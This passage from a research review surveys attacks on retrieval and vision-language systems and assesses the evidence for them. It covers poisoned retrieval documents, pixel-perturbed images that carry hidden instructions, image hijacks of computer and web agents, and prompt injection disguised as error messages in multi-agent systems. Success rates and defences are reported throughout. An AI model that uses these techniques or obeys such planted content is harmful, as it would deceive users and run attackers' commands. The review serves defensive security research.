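For text, *Adversarial Decoding* showed that a single readable document can be retrieved for a whole class of queries, such as those mentioning a particular name, and sway a RAG system's answers to them. When Zhang and colleagues tuned filters to catch 80% of these documents, a readability filter also rejected 63% of legitimate documents, and a statistical fluency filter rejected 17%. Documents made for one encoder did not work well on others.

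The best independent evidence on images is Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues' *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025). They attacked systems that embed pictures of whole pages, which developers increasingly use in RAG. One altered screenshot among about 1.2 million reached the top ten for 41.9% of unseen queries on one system and 26.4% on another. It ranked first for only 12% and 10%, compared with 85% for hubs among 5,000 photographs, even though the researchers had full access to the encoders and altered the page visibly. The larger collection and the specialised encoders may both have contributed to the lower rate. On other collections, the share of queries for which an altered screenshot reached the top five ranged from almost none to 69%.

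Zhuang and colleagues had much more success when they targeted small groups of known queries, with the altered page ranking first in every attempt. An attacker who wants to promote one product would probably take this approach. But they measured only retrieval, and none of these studies tested how retrieving an altered image affects a model's answer.

Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured both stages for text. Across 11 standard collections, a document containing only malicious instructions never reached the top five. Adding a few words optimised for a specific query put it there nearly every time on most of the collections, and cost about $0.21 per query with OpenAI's encoder. The attack needed no access to the encoder's internals, but each target query required a separate document, and documents optimised for one encoder worked better on some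 encoders than on others. They did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or use a second model to re-rank the results, both of which might make the attack harder.

A high retrieval rate is a poor guide to how often an attack changes the answer, which depended heavily on the system. In a simple RAG set-up, many open models gave the attacker's fixed answer almost every time they received the planted document. In an email assistant built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, the planted email was always among the top five results, but the assistant gave the attacker's answer in only 2% to 16% of trials. Some attempts to make the assistant take actions succeeded far more often.

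Habler and colleagues cite a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which one crafted document led a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, to repeat false facts. They do not describe it as an attack on embeddings, however, and a document about the right subject may be retrieved without any special optimisation.

Li and colleagues inserted false embeddings directly into the stored collection, near the centres of thousands of clusters. The planted items reached the top ten for up to 94.4% of queries on one question-answering collection, HotpotQA, but for under half on another with the same encoder. Li and colleagues call the number of planted items small, but it was 1% of the collection, or about 50,000 entries for HotpotQA's roughly five million documents. In a full RAG system, the attack lowered the score for overlap with the correct answers from 51.8 to 37.0. That drop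 shows that the answers got worse, but the score does not measure how often the model repeated the attacker's content.

An attacker would also need to write embeddings directly into the database, or persuade someone to download a dataset that already contains the false ones. The second route is plausible because developers do share such datasets. A developer could check a downloaded dataset with little computation by recomputing a few hundred randomly chosen embeddings with the original encoder. Several would probably not match, because the false embeddings do not come from the text stored beside them.

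## How can an image steer what a model says or does?

An adversarial illusion changes what a model recognises in a picture. With a self-interpreting image, the model still recognises the picture but answers questions about it differently. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user shows LLaVA, an open visual language model (VLM), a chart of a share price that drops sharply at the end, and asks how the drop could affect investor confidence. LLaVA answers that confidence could suffer. When the chart is replaced with a copy containing a hidden instruction to be positive, LLaVA answers that the drop could be an opportunity to buy at a lower price. Other copies lead it to praise Bitconnect, a cryptocurrency scheme, or to recommend a link that the attacker has chosen.

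LLaVA's answers about the altered copies meet both of the researchers' conditions for success, because they serve the attacker's aim and still respond to the user's question. For a question p about an image x, an answer y and an aim z, the researchers write the two conditions, in that order, as

α(y, z) = 1 and β(p, x, y) = 1,

The attacker doesn't know what the user will ask, so one image has to meet both conditions for many different questions.

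### How an image becomes a prompt

A VLM uses separate encoders to turn the user's question and the picture into embeddings. It joins these and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Researchers already knew how to steer language models with soft prompts, which are vectors tuned by gradient descent and placed among the model's inputs. An outsider can't insert vectors into someone else's chatbot but can give it an image, which its encoder will turn into vectors.

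To make such an image, Zhang's group first had ChatGPT write 100 questions about a picture and answer them with the desired slant. If fewer than 80% of the answers passed an automatic check for the slant, ChatGPT had to try again. The researchers trained on 40% of the question-answer pairs and kept the rest for testing. Writing pᵢ for the questions, yᵢ for the slanted answers and M for the VLM, they searched for the perturbation δ, within the usual bound ε, that minimises the average of

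L( M(pᵢ, x + δ), yᵢ ).

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model assigns a high probability to each word of the slanted answer. The search took 1 to 3.5 hours per image on one or two graphics processors.

The slanted answers differ from question to question, so the model can't match them all by repeating one sentence. The perturbation has to encode the slant they share. To show how this differs from forcing a fixed output, the researchers asked LLaVA about a diagram from their paper. Given an image trained on a fixed string, LLaVA replied "Yes, this is an excellent paper!" even when asked what meta-instructions are. Given a self-interpreting image with a negative slant, it called them a fancy way of saying "no practical use".

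### Do hidden instructions work as well as written ones?

The experiments used 15 photographs and 12 aims, which covered sentiment, language, formality, political bias, spam and links. *Soft Prompts Go Hard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the paper, tested MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, and the final version added InstructBLIP. All three are open models from 2023. The perturbation limit was 32/255, twice that of most illusions.

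The table shows results for seven of the aims. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that met the aim with no instruction, a written instruction and a hidden instruction, in that order. The written instruction is only for comparison, because a real attacker cannot type into the user's conversation.

| Aim | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 18 / 61 / 44 | 13 / 68 / 41 | 11 / 36 / 43 |
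| Negative sentiment | 16 / 16 / 33 | 3 / 25 / 5 | 26 / 2 / 18 |
| Spanish | 0 / 79 / 80 | 0 / 1 / 21 | 0 / 1 / 37 |
| Informal style | 1 / 60 / 18 | 2 / 2 / 36 | 7 / 99 / 21 |
| Republican bias | 0 / 22 / 45 | 0 / 27 / 18 | 0 / 13 / 27 |
| Spam | 0 / 36 / 51 | 0 / 9 / 33 | 0 / 1 / 49 |
| Attacker's link | 0 / 11 / 22 | 0 / 9 / 25 | 0 / 1 / 31 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all twelve hidden instructions work about as well as written ones. The hidden instructions did at least as well in 27 of the 36 combinations of aim and model, but these models follow written instructions poorly. InstructBLIP, for example, wrote formally 94% of the time with no instruction and only 13% of the time when told to. Three of the aims (English, formal style and neutral sentiment) also match what the models mostly did without instructions.

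Clean images are a better comparison, and against them the attack clearly worked for spam, links, political bias and foreign languages. It did badly at making answers negative. Negative sentiment rose only from 3% to 5% on LLaVA and fell from 26% to 18% on InstructBLIP. So the attack can add things that an answer would otherwise not contain, but it is less reliable at changing the tone.

A less visible perturbation also weakens the attack. When the researchers halved the limit on how much each pixel value could change, to 16/255, positive answers from MiniGPT-4 fell from 44% to 26%, not far above the 18% for clean images. They also tried limiting the total change across the picture instead. The loosest of these limits produced 83% positive answers, more than the written instruction did, and the strictest produced 25%.

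### Would anyone believe the answers?

ChatGPT judged about 96% of the answers relevant to the picture and the question, compared with none of the answers from jailbreaking images. The paper reports relevance separately from success in achieving the attacker's aim. But because so few answers were irrelevant, the share that were both relevant and successful can't be much lower than the success rates in the table.

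However, a relevant answer isn't necessarily plausible. One image with a Republican slant led LLaVA to say that an apple is red to symbolise the blood of Americans who died for freedom. That answer is about the apple, but it would probably make a user suspicious. LLaVA's descriptions of a photograph of armed men are more worrying. It called the men a liberation army or terrorists, depending on the hidden instruction, and a user who knew nothing about the photograph could not easily tell that either description was planted.

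The perturbations also change how the encoder represents the image more than the relevance scores suggest. On MiniGPT-4, the altered images had an average similarity of 0.58 to the originals, close to the 0.54 for unrelated images and below the 0.69 for harmless edits such as blurring or flipping.

Without a user study, it is also unknown whether people would find the slanted answers convincing, or whether negative slants would be more persuasive than positive ones.

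### Transfer and defences

The researchers also took images made on one version of MiniGPT-4 and tried them on five other models. They report average success rates across the four open models of 39% for positive, 33% for negative and 80% for neutral sentiment. On the fifth, OpenAI's GPT-4o, positive and negative steering failed. Positive answers fell from 28% to 23%, and negative ones rose only from 5% to 6%.

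The averages are also inflated because the researchers tested ten versions of each image, saved at different points in the search, and kept the most successful. This may explain why images made for MiniGPT-4 got negative answers from InstructBLIP 42% of the time, while images made for InstructBLIP did so only 18% of the time. The paper calls the transfer results robust, which is true at most for open models of the same generation.

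JPEG compression worked well against the basic attack on MiniGPT-4. With it, 23% of answers were positive and 10% negative, close to the 18% and 16% for clean images. DiffPure did about as well. According to the paper's text, Gaussian noise (small random changes to every pixel) also worked, but the paper's table shows 66% positive answers with noise and 44% with no defence. Unless the table contains an error, noise did not stop the attack.

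An adaptive attack with a visible patch still got 52% positive answers after JPEG compression, but only 25% after DiffPure. The researchers call these tests preliminary and did not find an adaptive attack that was also inconspicuous. Comparing an image's embedding with those of slightly altered copies could expose many of the attack images on MiniGPT-4, where the average similarity was 0.86 for clean images and 0.61 for attack images. On LLaVA the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, too close to distinguish the two kinds of image reliably.

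### From answers to actions

Zhang and colleagues tested only chatbots, but other groups have since shown that altered images can also change what agents do. However, those groups' attacks train the image to produce a particular command or choice, and none of the experiments below used meta-instructions.

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents that use screenshots to operate a Windows computer. They hid the perturbation in a desktop wallpaper or a social media post, where it covered about a seventh of the screen. They trained it to make the model write a complete malicious program, which the agent would then run. An image trained on one screenshot never worked on another. Images trained on many combinations of screens and user requests worked on new combinations at least 75% of the time. When the agent first had to navigate to the social media site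 itself, images worked on new screens 38% to 67% of the time.

The same image could hijack three versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision at least nine times in ten because the researchers had trained the image on all three. It failed on a fourth version from the same family. Aichberger and colleagues argue that if agents became as popular as chatbots, even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers. This estimate holds only if the image reaches hundreds of millions of agents.

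They counted an attack as successful if the model produced exactly the right text, but a real agent may fail to act on that text. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks succeeded at each stage in 600 trials with five open models. The model wrote the attacker's command in 84.5% of trials, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the command did damage in 20.3%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B wrote the command every time but never did damage, while Qwen3.5-4B did damage in 55.8% of trials. In some successful attacks, the agent ran the command and then returned to the user's task, so the user might not have noticed.

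In a separate test, this attack worked in 11 of 12 trials when the image appeared where Liu and colleagues had trained it, but in none of 96 trials when they moved it elsewhere on the page. An attacker would therefore need to know fairly precisely where a website will display the image.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, largely overcame this problem by training each image on many page layouts. They altered the product or profile photograph in one listing on a page so that the agent would choose that listing. The attack succeeded in 91.9% of 2,250 tasks in which the agent had chosen something else without the attack. The success rate fell by only about two to eight percentage points on new layouts. When they let one type of agent finish its tasks, it bought, booked or selected the attacker's listing in 86.9%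 of them.

Of these experiments, this comes closest to a self-interpreting image. Several listings can satisfy a request for a carpet, just as several answers can suit a question about a chart, so the user may not realise that anything went wrong. The price could reveal the attack, but agents can miss that too. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), one shopping agent picked the more expensive of two products 82% of the time with altered photographs, compared with 4% with unaltered ones and 32% with a visible "Best Deal" label.

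All these rates come from open models that the attackers had full access to. When Han and colleagues tried their images on other models, the images worked 81% to 94% of the time on close relatives of the original model and 5% to 24% of the time on models from different families.

Defences protected agents less well than chatbots. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate only from 91.9% to 75.2%, perhaps because the attacker needs to change only a few words of the model's output. Stronger random noise cut the rate to 45.7%, but the agents completed only 58.5% of their ordinary tasks. Three defences designed for agents look for planted text, mismatched image captions or risky actions, and none brought the rate below 86.5%. Giving the listings random labels reduced it to 11.7%, but mainly because the agents stopped working properly, with their accuracy on ordinary tasks falling to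 15.9%.

### Current commercial models

GPT-4o resisted the self-interpreting images, but more recent transfer attacks affect commercial models. In these attacks, an attacker uses open encoders to make an image resemble a different picture, then asks a closed model to describe it. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *One Attack to Fool Them All* reports 77.1% over ten frontier models. On six of them, the success rate rose from 47.7% to 81.4% when the limit on pixel changes was raised from 8/255 to 16/255.

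Newer models are not necessarily safer. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports 69.2% for Claude 4.6 and 76.5% for Claude 4.7. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the researchers uploaded an altered panda photo to three commercial chatbots through their ordinary web pages, and all three described a dog.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as success. Researchers score how similar the model's description is to a description of the target picture, from 0 to 1. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* uses a success threshold of 0.3 in one test. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports results at a threshold of 0.9, where its own attack, the strongest it tested, succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time. Commercial models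 therefore often describe something like the attacker's picture but seldom match it closely.

The attacks in these studies are illusions that make a model misidentify what an image shows. A user who can see the panda will notice the mistake, but an agent working alone has no user to catch it. The studies tested descriptions, so they do not show how often a commercial agent would act on such a mistake, or whether an image could slant a commercial model's answers without changing what the model recognizes in it.

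### Attacks that use words

Evidence on commercial agents is stronger for indirect prompt injection in text, which needs no perturbation. Shmatikov's group has studied a version that targets systems of several agents, where an orchestrator model decides which agent acts next, based partly on reports from the others. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) disguised their instructions as an error message saying that the system had to run a file to read it. The agent that opened the file passed the message on, and the orchestrator trusted it because it came from one of its own agents.

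Malicious web pages got three open-source systems to run the attacker's code 45% to 64% of the time, averaged over models. In one test, an agent refused to write harmful code, but a second agent then wrote it and a third ran it. Triedman and colleagues say that images and audio can also deliver the attack, but it seems to work through the content of the message rather than altered pixels.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in files, program output and other material that agents read during 40 long computing tasks. Across 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9%. More capable models were only slightly safer. On a set of cases where attacks had worked unusually often, adding warnings to the agents' own instructions cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but made some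 models less useful. With separate filters that screen text for unsafe content, about 44% of attacks still succeeded.

An attack's success rate can be low even when models don't recognise the attack. Nguyen and colleagues found that no model explicitly refused more than 1% of the time. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve frontier models, mostly with text, and found that agents that avoided harm had often failed to recognise the attack. Some may have been safe only because they weren't competent enough to carry it out, as with UI-TARS in the image experiments. That protection would disappear as agents improve.
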